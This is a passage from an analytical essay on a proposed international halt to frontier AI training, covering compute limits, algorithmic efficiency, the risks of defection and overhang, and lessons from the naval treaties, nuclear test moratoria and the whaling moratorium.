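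The buffer shrinks as algorithms improve, so the treaty's governing bodies would have to keep lowering the limits. Under the draft, the head of its technical body can lower a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto. If they disagree, the limit stays the same even as better algorithms make it less restrictive.

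### How quickly efficiency improves

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports a similar figure for models with published weights, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early 2026 essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The published estimates it collects span an even wider range, because companies often keep their training computation secret and benchmarks soon become too easy to track progress.

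*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing AI capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 per year from 2023 to 2025. This rate is probably more relevant to a halt, since a small defector would start by copying what others had already done.

Progress may have sped up since then. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early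 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Larger training runs also lower the loss, so this is not a rate of algorithmic progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of its own code and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blogger doubts it. Two broader indexes of capability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

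The same data show how AI can keep improving despite a limit on one ingredient. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet its models became far more capable. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which models practise solving problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Scher and colleagues count reinforcement learning as training, which closes that gap but doesn't address better methods.

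### How far the limit would have to fall in five years

Suppose a halt begins with a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and governments want to keep the best lawful model no more capable than it was on the first day. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it will fall by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, in five years. Governments would then have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which is below the level where monitoring begins under the draft treaty.

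Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would take two years to reach the original limit but three days to reach the new one. A single H100, which cost around $31,000 in 2025, would reach the new limit in about seven weeks.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Limit after five years (FLOP) | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (invented, for a halt that slows research) | 2.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 197 days |
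| 2 times (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 23 days |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3 days |
| 10 times (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10<sup>19</sup> | about 10 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe. A run of 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP is the size of a small experiment, and it seems unlikely that anyone will soon train a near-frontier model of 2025 with so little computation. Many improvements work better at larger scale, so part of the measured progress may have come from companies using more computation each year. Epoch AI describes tests in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the apparent gains would have been much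 smaller if computation had not grown.

If so, a compute limit would slow the progress that undermines it. Patel and Han (2026) offer some support in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or slightly less than doubling each year. But they tested only pretraining, and only on a small scale. The researcher Tom Davidson is less sure that scale matters so much. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), he guesses that AI companies remeasure their progress every few months, in which case growing computation has barely inflated their own figures.

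Patel and Han's result also suggests that a ban on algorithm research would have to cover data, where improvement can look like ordinary cleaning and sorting. Existing models make data harder to control because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance for about 3% of the computation. If a halt left today's models running, millions of people would still have access to models whose output could be used this way.

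### How the number of possible defectors grows

Early in a halt, few parties could break it in a way that mattered. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and Scher and colleagues think that if only those two stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A defector could catch up faster by starting from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, than by starting from nothing.

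A defector with chips could also build data centres quickly. Finke cites Epoch AI data in which the fastest planned gigawatt data centre takes 12 months to build and the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. If a country outside the treaty obtained enough chips, treaty members might have only four months before it caught up.

Defectors also become harder to find as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. If efficiency triples every year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below a single H100 in the third year to give the same protection. By the fifth year, gaming computers could reach it.

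Lowering the chip threshold would weaken the halt's legitimacy as well as raise its cost. A rule that began with a handful of companies would apply to universities, small businesses and eventually people at home, most of whom never wanted to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues call the monitoring of consumer computers "certainly not morally desirable" and doubt that it is possible. This is their main reason for restricting research, because governments can leave the threshold where it is if the research stops. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers among them.

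### The overhang argument

Chips and ideas that nobody is allowed to use for frontier training could pile up during a halt, a buildup researchers call an overhang. Anyone who then broke the halt would advance suddenly instead of gradually.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a well-known version of the argument in 2023. Most pause proposals then restricted training but not the development of better chips. The computation available per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. If governments then lifted the pause suddenly, developers could immediately train far larger models. Belrose thought safety depends on finding mistakes in one generation of AI before building the next, and a sudden jump would leave less time for this. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but Belrose doubted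 that politicians would manage it.

The stock of AI chips is now growing much faster than their price is falling. According to Epoch AI, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. If that continued for two years while efficiency tripled annually, a country whose stock grew at the same rate as the world's could train with about 60 times its original effective compute (the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency). If it trained secretly, its rivals would still be obeying the old limit when they found out. In the compliance condition, the gain from defecting would have grown before anyone broke the rules.

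This growth in chips depends on people continuing to buy them. Many might not if they couldn't use them to train better AI. Scher and colleagues would also let the Executive Council cap annual production to prevent stockpiling, and would prohibit research into faster AI chips. They considered having governments destroy existing chips and dismantle the supply chain, and estimated that a defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this because people would lose the AI they already use.

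Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts looked for historical examples of overhang in "Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?" (2023) and found no good ones. Progress that had stalled did not usually jump back to its old trend. Some supporters of a pause also reply that an overhang would at worst return developers to the level they would have reached anyway. That's true, but Belrose was concerned about how suddenly they would reach it.

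Ideas are harder to cap than chips, and OpenAI may be a small example. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous forum comment, attributes the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss to the company finally scaling up pretraining after struggling to do so for two years. On this account, OpenAI could then apply two years of accumulated research and use its spare computation at once. The commenter doesn't claim to be certain. If the explanation is right, an overhang of unused research and computation can build up in two years inside one company.

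AI itself may also have caused the acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for this, which is AI doubling the pace of progress from before it contributed much. If a halt let people keep using models that speed up AI research, ideas could build up faster than Belrose imagined in 2023. Whichever explanation is right, governments would have to control research as well as chips, and research is harder to inspect.

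### What people would give up

The largest estimates of the benefits lost to delay come from people who expect advanced AI to transform medicine. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells AI, predicted in 2024 that it could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

In "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without much better medicine. Suppose a typical person has 40 years left, but would have 1,400 if their yearly risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Building superintelligence would then raise their life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe was above about 97%. But waiting can make superintelligence safer, so Bostrom didn't conclude that developers should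 rush. In many versions of the model, the best plan was to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

A rough calculation shows why a long halt is harder to justify on this view than a short one. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, a year's delay has to reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 0.75 percentage points to break even. The first year of safety research might easily achieve that, but the tenth might not if researchers solve the easiest problems first.

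The 2026 calculation counts only people who are already alive. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) also counted future generations, and argued that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. But governments answer to living voters, so the 2026 calculation is probably a better guide to the pressure they would face.

Economic estimates vary just as widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. Goldman Sachs had forecast a 7% rise in world output over a similar period. In a 2021 report, Davidson thought it plausible that AI able to do nearly all human work could produce growth of 30% a year. A halt might sacrifice little of the first two gains, because businesses could get much of them by adopting existing AI,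 but it would sacrifice nearly all of the third.

Delay might increase the total risk. "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell, models a world in which each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe and richer societies spend more on safety. In the model, yearly risk rises with technology at first and then falls, so faster growth can reduce the total risk by shortening the time spent at the most dangerous levels. If people can already use AI to help make biological weapons, a halt would prolong that danger. But this argument depends on the risk coming from time spent at a given level. If most of the risk comes from the step to superintelligence, as supporters of a halt believe, waiting adds little risk and gives people time to prepare.

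A halt would hurt AI companies sooner than patients or workers. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A company spending at that rate could still use its chips to run existing models, but it would have a strong reason to lobby for permission to train better ones.

### Why the costs might fall instead

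Some of these pressures would be strongest at the start of a halt. Companies could renegotiate or cancel contracts, and investors who had paid for rapid growth would take their losses once. AI chips usually last only a few years, so by the fifth year a company would have replaced most of its original chips or decided not to. The remaining businesses would earn money from permitted AI, and some might prefer a rule that kept new competitors from overtaking them.

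People would also keep finding uses for the models they had. The price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, according to *The Price of Progress*. The price would probably fall more slowly if governments restricted research on chips and algorithms, but even a slower fall would let more hospitals, schools and small firms afford today's best models.

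Safety research could make the wait easier to accept, especially if it brought the end of the halt closer. Belrose doubted that it would make much progress, because researchers limited to models no stronger than GPT-4 couldn't test their ideas on the systems that mattered. A halt beginning in late 2026 would give researchers much more capable models to study, and Scher and colleagues would allow exceptions to the training limit for safety evaluations. Good results could also weaken the halt, since a government that believed it could now build superintelligence safely would have less reason to wait for the others.

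## Arms halts between rivals: battleships and nuclear tests

Rival great powers have halted work on major weapons before. In 1922 five naval powers stopped building most battleships, and that halt lasted almost fifteen years. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but that moratorium lasted less than three years. The largest nuclear powers have again gone without tests since the 1990s, although the treaty banning them has never come into force. The parties to each halt agreed something different about how it would end, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether halts fail for lack of an exit condition or for other reasons.

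### The battleship halt of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned new battleships that would strain their budgets. On 6 February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy, partly to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament". The treaty, reprinted in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), required them to scrap many of their capital ships, defined as warships other than aircraft carriers that displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried guns wider than 8 inches. With a few exceptions, it also barred them from starting new ones for ten years from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened. Britain could build two, and France and Italy could start some from 1927.

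The treaty also set ceilings on the total tonnage of each navy:

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

Japan's ceilings were three-fifths of the American and British ones, so the arrangement became known as the 5:5:3 ratio.

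The halt on new ships was due to end in November 1931. In a second treaty, signed in London in 1930, the powers extended it to the end of 1936. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the clause. The ratio had only a minimum term. It would bind all five powers until 31 December 1936, then stay in force until two years after one of them gave notice. Finke's survey of earlier treaties puts Japan's notice at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it less than 13 years after signing.

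The halt held for its full term. Apart from the two ships allowed to Britain, the three leading navies started no capital ships until 1937. No inspectors enforced the halt. The parties only had to tell one another the dates and main dimensions of each new ship, but a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide in a shipyard.

Competition moved to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. Navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard one, and by 1930 they had built or ordered dozens. A conference in Geneva failed in 1927 because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruiser limits. The London treaty capped cruisers with 8-inch guns at 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. It also closed a gap in the definition of an aircraft carrier, which had covered only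 ships above 10,000 tons. Japan had already started building a smaller carrier, the *Ryūjō*, to take advantage of that gap.

Developers under a compute limit might likewise put more effort into data and algorithms. The naval powers took eight years to close their main loophole, and they could wait that long because warships improved slowly.

### Japan's objection to a fixed lower rank

Japan's naval staff had wanted 70% of American strength. According to the historian Sadao Asada in *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), its planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be at least 50% larger than the defending fleet. With 70% of American tonnage, Japan would face a ratio of 1.43 to 1 and could expect to hold out. With 60%, the ratio would be 1.67 to 1, above that threshold. The chief Japanese delegate, Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, accepted 60% because Japan could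 not hope to outbuild the United States. In return, the Americans and British agreed not to strengthen their bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

Many Japanese officers never accepted the bargain. The London treaty gave Japan close to 70% of American tonnage in cruisers, destroyers and submarines combined, but the naval staff denounced it, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had approved it. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, a former head of American codebreaking, revealed that the United States had read the Japanese delegation's instructions during the Washington conference and knew Japan would settle for 60% in capital ships.

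In November 1934 the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hirosi Saito, told an audience in Philadelphia that Japan wanted to replace the ratio with one upper limit for all navies, according to a newspaper report, Papers Past's *No Ratios*. On 29 December he delivered Japan's notice to end the treaty in 1936, two days before the deadline. The formal letter, reprinted in the German legal chronicle *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), gave no reason, and the treaty did not require one. In a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and the abolition or strict limitation of "aggressive war vessels". He also said that Japan would discard half its navy in exchange for a common limit, according to Papers Past's *Japan to Act*.

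The US secretary of state replied the same day, arguing in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934) that nations were entitled to equal security, which did not mean equal fleets, because their defensive needs differed. Each government defended a rule that suited it. With equal fleets, Japan would have dominated the western Pacific, since the United States also had an Atlantic coast to guard. The ratio kept Japan weaker than the country whose fleet it most feared.

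Japan could leave the treaty but had no way to earn a higher ratio within it. In that respect the ratio resembled an open-ended halt, and Japan's complaint resembles Chinese critics' accusation that an AI slowdown would freeze rivals in place. A scheduled review of the ratio might have given Japanese moderates something to defend.

Rivalry explains the failure of the Washington Naval Treaty better than its wording does. A schedule for Japanese parity probably wouldn't have saved it. Japan's army had conquered Manchuria in 1931 and 1932, and in 1933 the government announced that it was leaving the League of Nations. Two days before Japan gave notice that it was also leaving the treaty, Joseph Grew, the US ambassador in Tokyo, sent a dispatch describing Japanese ambitions to dominate China, the Philippines and the Dutch East Indies (*The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*,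 1934). He urged Washington to keep the ratio "regardless of cost". It is hard to imagine an American government agreeing to a schedule for parity in those circumstances.

In the dispatch, Grew also judged that Japanese leaders had based their policy on the belief that the United States would never build even the ships the treaty allowed, because of the Depression and the strength of American pacifism. In terms of the compliance condition, racing looked better to Japan in 1934 than it had to Kato in 1922. Grew expected Japan to compromise once American shipbuilding proved its leaders wrong, and pointed out that the Japanese army and navy already took about 47% of the national budget.

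That forecast was wrong. Japan walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaties expired, and in November Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit.

The end date did affect how the halt ended. Japan cheated on the size of its cruisers, but it waited until it was legally free to start a new battleship, and its rivals had two years' warning. The date also gave the treaty's Japanese opponents a deadline to campaign for. The powers had not agreed on what would come next, though they had promised in London to meet in 1935 and write a successor, according to a copy of the treaty in the National Library of New Zealand. Without Japan, the successor that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 was of little use. It was meant to last almost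 seven years, but they raised its limit on battleship size in 1938.

### A test moratorium with no treaty, 1958 to 1961

Fear of radioactive fallout had made nuclear tests unpopular by the mid-1950s. President Eisenhower was interested in stopping them, but according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, his administration was divided. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought tests kept the United States ahead of the Soviet Union.

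In August 1958, Western and Soviet scientists meeting in Geneva concluded that an international system could detect nuclear tests. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to stop testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, provided that the Soviet Union did not resume. As part of a treaty, the United States would then renew the suspension year by year if the inspection system was working and the parties were making progress on broader arms control. If either condition failed, the halt would end by default.

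The Soviet government accepted talks but wanted to limit them to two or three weeks, according to its note in United Nations records. The talks lasted more than three years.

The United States and Britain stopped testing when the talks opened on 31 October 1958. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. In *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but it would not resume testing "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped too. The moratorium therefore consisted of separate promises by three governments, with no treaty, no inspectors and no agreement on what would count as a breach.

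Underground tests soon proved harder to detect than the scientists had thought. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting* from December 1959, Secretary of State Christian Herter recalled that they had judged the monitoring system largely by a single underground explosion. American tests in October 1958 had since shown that the signals were weaker than expected, so more earthquakes could be mistaken for bombs. According to a summary in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the physicist Harold Brown reported that "foolproof detection" was impossible and that the United States should resume testing. According to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*, Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, had already gone on television to call for new tests and said the country must not fall behind.

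In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), Eisenhower announced on 29 December that the moratorium would expire in two days. The United States would then consider itself "free to resume" testing but would announce any tests in advance. It did not resume testing, but the halt now had no end date, and the United States said it was not bound by it.

The Soviet promise was also conditional. In August 1959 the Soviet government resolved not to test unless "the Western Powers" did, according to *Atom Tests* (1959), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Nobody had settled whether that phrase included France, which had made no promise to stop. France exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960 and tested three more times by April 1961, the last during an attempted coup by French generals in Algeria.

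Negotiators came closest to a treaty in early 1960. Both sides considered a ban on all but small underground tests and a temporary moratorium on the small ones, but they disagreed about how long the moratorium should last. In May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and a summit in Paris collapsed. The document list in the State Department's *August 1961* shows that on 15 August 1961 American officials sent their negotiators guidance on the still-open question of what would happen when the moratorium on small tests ended. By then Soviet leaders had decided to test.

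### Why the Soviet Union resumed testing

The Soviet government announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear tests, and it exploded the first bomb on 1 September. According to Realtime 1960s' *Soviets to Resume Nuclear Tests, Claim to Have "Super-Bomb"*, it blamed the "threatening attitude" of the United States and its allies over Berlin and said its scientists could now build bombs as powerful as 100 million tons of TNT. It also complained about the French tests. The White House (1961) called Berlin a "pretext" and accused the Soviet Union of creating the crisis there.

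There is good evidence that preparations began well before the announcement. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, the British Foreign Office pointed out that such tests take a long time to arrange, so the Soviet Union must have been preparing them during the Geneva talks. In the United States Intelligence Board's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), American intelligence agencies also judged that work at the test sites had gone on "for many months" as a contingency, and that Soviet leaders had probably made the final decision in late July.

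The decision to resume testing may have come earlier than that. In his *Memoirs* (1990), the Soviet bomb designer Andrei Sakharov described a meeting on 10 July at which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told scientists that tests would resume in the autumn and rebuked Sakharov for objecting. The Wilson Center's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) shows that Khrushchev met President Kennedy's disarmament adviser sixteen days later to discuss an end to testing, among other subjects.

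These preparations don't prove that the Soviet Union had always planned to break the moratorium, since the Americans were considering tests too. Atomic Energy Commission notes from June 1961, in an archive kept by the human rights group ICAAD, record one official's view that the United States should be ready to resume testing before disarmament talks opened at the end of July. The commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, replied that it would be extremely difficult to prepare any tests by 1 August. Kennedy ordered new underground tests on 5 September, and the first took place ten days later.

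The intelligence estimate gave both military and political reasons for the Soviet decision to resume testing. The most urgent military reason was probably to develop missile defences, though Soviet designers also wanted to test very large bombs and make warheads lighter. Western firmness over Berlin then added a political motive. The CIA (1961) thought that earlier measures, such as a military air show and a larger defence budget, had failed to change Western attitudes, and that tests must have seemed a more forceful way to show strength. It also noted that Soviet leaders had to decide "without the benefit of prior US resumption". They would apparently have preferred the Americans to break the moratorium first and take the blame.

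An agreed term with a notice period might have given the Americans more than two days' warning, but it would not have ended the dispute over Berlin or the generals' wish to test new weapons. The three governments also clearly intended the moratorium to end with a treaty replacing it. They failed to reach one mainly because they could not agree on inspections to verify compliance. In January 1963 the Soviet Union was still offering two or three on-site inspections a year while the West wanted at least eight to ten, according to Papers Past's *Kennedy Halts Underground Tests*. Rivalry explains why the moratorium collapsed when it did, and the missing end date made the collapse more sudden.

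The Soviet tests that followed look much like the overhang that critics of an AI pause fear. The Soviet Union carried out more than 40 tests in about two months, including one of about 50 megatons on 30 October that is still the largest human-made explosion. Its designers had been unable to test new ideas for almost three years, but the moratorium did not bar them from preparing. Eisenhower had likewise said that American weapons research would continue in the laboratory.

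### What the 1963 treaty changed

In early September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban only the tests that spread fallout, without new inspections. Khrushchev refused. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, the three governments signed a treaty much like the one he had rejected. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Governments could detect these tests from outside a rival's territory, but Kennedy still considered a few on-site inspections essential for a full ban, as he had explained in *Statement by the President on Nuclear Test Inspection* (1962).

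The tradeoff was that underground testing continued, and nuclear powers used it to go on developing new weapons, as Hall (2026) points out in *30 years later*, a history of the test ban by an anti-nuclear campaigner. The treaty changed the parties' behaviour much less than the moratorium it followed, which makes it much shallower by the standard Downs and colleagues recommend. But it has no end date and has lasted more than sixty years. An agreement without an exit condition can therefore last through intense rivalry, at least when the parties can check compliance and remain free to do most of what they want.

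### Why the test moratoria since the 1990s have lasted

The current moratoria go further, because they also cover underground tests. They started as short-term measures. Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev announced a one-year halt in October 1991, France suspended testing in April 1992 for the rest of that year, and the US Congress imposed a nine-month halt that autumn. Governments then kept renewing them. France resumed testing for a last series of six tests in 1995 and 1996, and China stopped testing in July 1996.

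In September 1996, countries began to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and has no end date. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries have signed it and 179 have ratified it. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in September 2017.

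The test ban treaty has some influence even though it is not in force. Countries that have signed a treaty are supposed not to undermine its purpose while they wait to ratify it. *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups published by the Arms Control Association, recalls that in 2016 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council said any nuclear test would undermine the treaty's purpose. It also notes that countries agreed in 1995 to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely on the basis of a commitment to finish negotiating the test ban. A nuclear power that resumed testing would risk a dispute with many countries that had given up nuclear weapons.

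It probably matters more that countries have little temptation to test. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests, and it now maintains its weapons with the help of computer simulation and laboratory experiments. Experts interviewed for *Experts*, a Defense News report (Losey, 2025), expected other countries to follow if the United States resumed full tests, which would give them a chance to catch up. The United States, as the leader, therefore benefits from the halt. China has carried out only about 45 tests, so it might learn more from new ones, but testing again would also free the United States, Russia and India to test.

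The nuclear test moratoria appear to be a real case of the worked example's halt in which temptation never exceeds tolerance. New warhead designs have not become steadily more valuable, and no government expects a few more tests to give it a lasting advantage over the others. Supporters of an AI halt can cite the moratoria as evidence that a halt needs no agreed end, but only if they can also keep the temptation to build better AI from growing.

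The moratoria have also survived tests by others. President Clinton had linked the American halt to restraint elsewhere, and when China tested in October 1993, he ordered preparations for a test but never carried one out. The United States also did not resume testing after the French series, or after India and Pakistan tested in 1998. Governments following a grim trigger, which ends cooperation permanently after one violation, would have resumed testing. The governments that held back could be patient because one more explosion by a rival made little difference to their security. A government that discovered a secret training run aimed at superintelligence would find it much harder to be patient.

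Formal equality may also have helped. The test ban prohibits nuclear explosions equally for every country. In practice it preserves the American lead in test data, but no government has to accept in writing a lower limit than its rivals, the way Japan did in 1922.

### The American instruction to test in October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary left it unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile tests. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon denied any plan for explosive tests. In late September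 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations reported that the United States had carried out no explosive tests and that Trump had not repeated the claim.

The accusations behind the instruction have become more specific. In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. It has also accused Russia of very small tests. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a group that campaigns for the test ban, said in the group's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the administration had taken no active steps to resume testing that year. He believed the White House was still exploring its options.

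In a second talk that October, Kimball said that data on the 2020 event from the treaty's monitoring network and other seismic stations were inconclusive. The network works better than its designers expected, but it may miss a very small explosion or fail to distinguish one from an earthquake. Inspectors could help settle such a dispute by visiting the site at short notice, but they have no right to do so until the treaty comes into force.

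Meanwhile, the NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada on 30 September 2026 to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. In *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, Trevithick (2026) linked the experiment to the alleged Chinese testing. In a decoupled test, a large underground cavity muffles the shock so that distant instruments record a much weaker signal.

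Kimball's group and others suggested in 2005 that nuclear powers take steps at their test sites to reassure one another, but some governments called the idea premature. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, proposed that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material but produce no self-sustaining chain reaction. If they had done this, each could have answered some accusations before they became a reason to test.

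The strain on the moratorium in 2026 thus comes from rivalry and from the difficulty of verifying very small explosions. The lack of an end date has little to do with the American accusations or the alleged Chinese and Russian conduct. An AI halt would be even harder to verify, because forbidden AI research doesn't produce the tremors that even a muffled nuclear explosion does.

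## The whaling moratorium: exit criteria prepared but never used

Many supporters of an AI pause have in mind a halt that lasts until scientists know how to continue safely. The halt on commercial whaling comes closer to this than the battleship halt, which ended on a fixed date, or the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which the governments involved expected a treaty to replace. In 1982 members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which regulates whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero and to review the decision by 1990. Their scientists then spent eight years designing a way to set safe limits, and the members accepted it in 1994. They have never used it, and the zero limits are still in force.

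### A pause with a promised review

Under the IWC's founding treaty of 1946, members conserve whales to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry", a phrase quoted in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018). Members can change the detailed rules by a three-quarters majority, but a change doesn't apply to a country that objects to it in time.

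The International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted the moratorium in 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, according to testimony to the U.S. Congress (1982). Catch limits of zero took effect with the 1985/86 season on the open ocean and the 1986 season near coasts. Under the clause reprinted in the IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, members would keep the limits under review, based on "the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, they would also assess the effects on whale stocks and "consider modification of this provision".

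The IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, a short official history, gives two main reasons for the vote. Scientists lacked the information to apply the existing method of setting catch limits, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Research could supply the missing information, but better data on whale numbers would not satisfy a government that thought killing whales was wrong.

The review clause also committed members only to considering new limits, which was less than whalers hoped. The zero limits would stay until three-quarters of those voting agreed to replace them, so just over a quarter could keep the halt going forever. If the limits had lapsed in 1990 unless members renewed them, the same voting rule would have let a minority of whaling countries and their allies end the halt.

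### How the catch-limit formula works

The new method, called the Revised Management Procedure, needs only two kinds of data for each stock (a group of whales of one species living in one area). These are the number of whales people have killed there each year and an estimate of how many are alive, usually from counts made at sea.

A computer model starts with a guess at how large the stock was before whaling and how fast it can grow. Year by year, it subtracts the recorded catch and adds new growth, which slows as the stock nears its original size. Scientists compare the result with the survey estimates, then repeat the calculation for many other starting guesses, giving more weight to those that fit the surveys better. For each set of guesses, the yearly catch limit is

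L = 3μ(D − 0.54)N.

N is the current number of whales, D is that number as a share of the original stock, and μ measures how productive the stock is, on a scale from 0 to 5%. If D is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. The calculation produces a range of possible limits, and the procedure selects one slightly below the middle. Poor surveys widen the range, which usually lowers the limit, so countries that want to hunt more have a reason to count whales carefully.

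For a stock that once numbered 100,000, with a productivity of 2%, the formula gives these limits:

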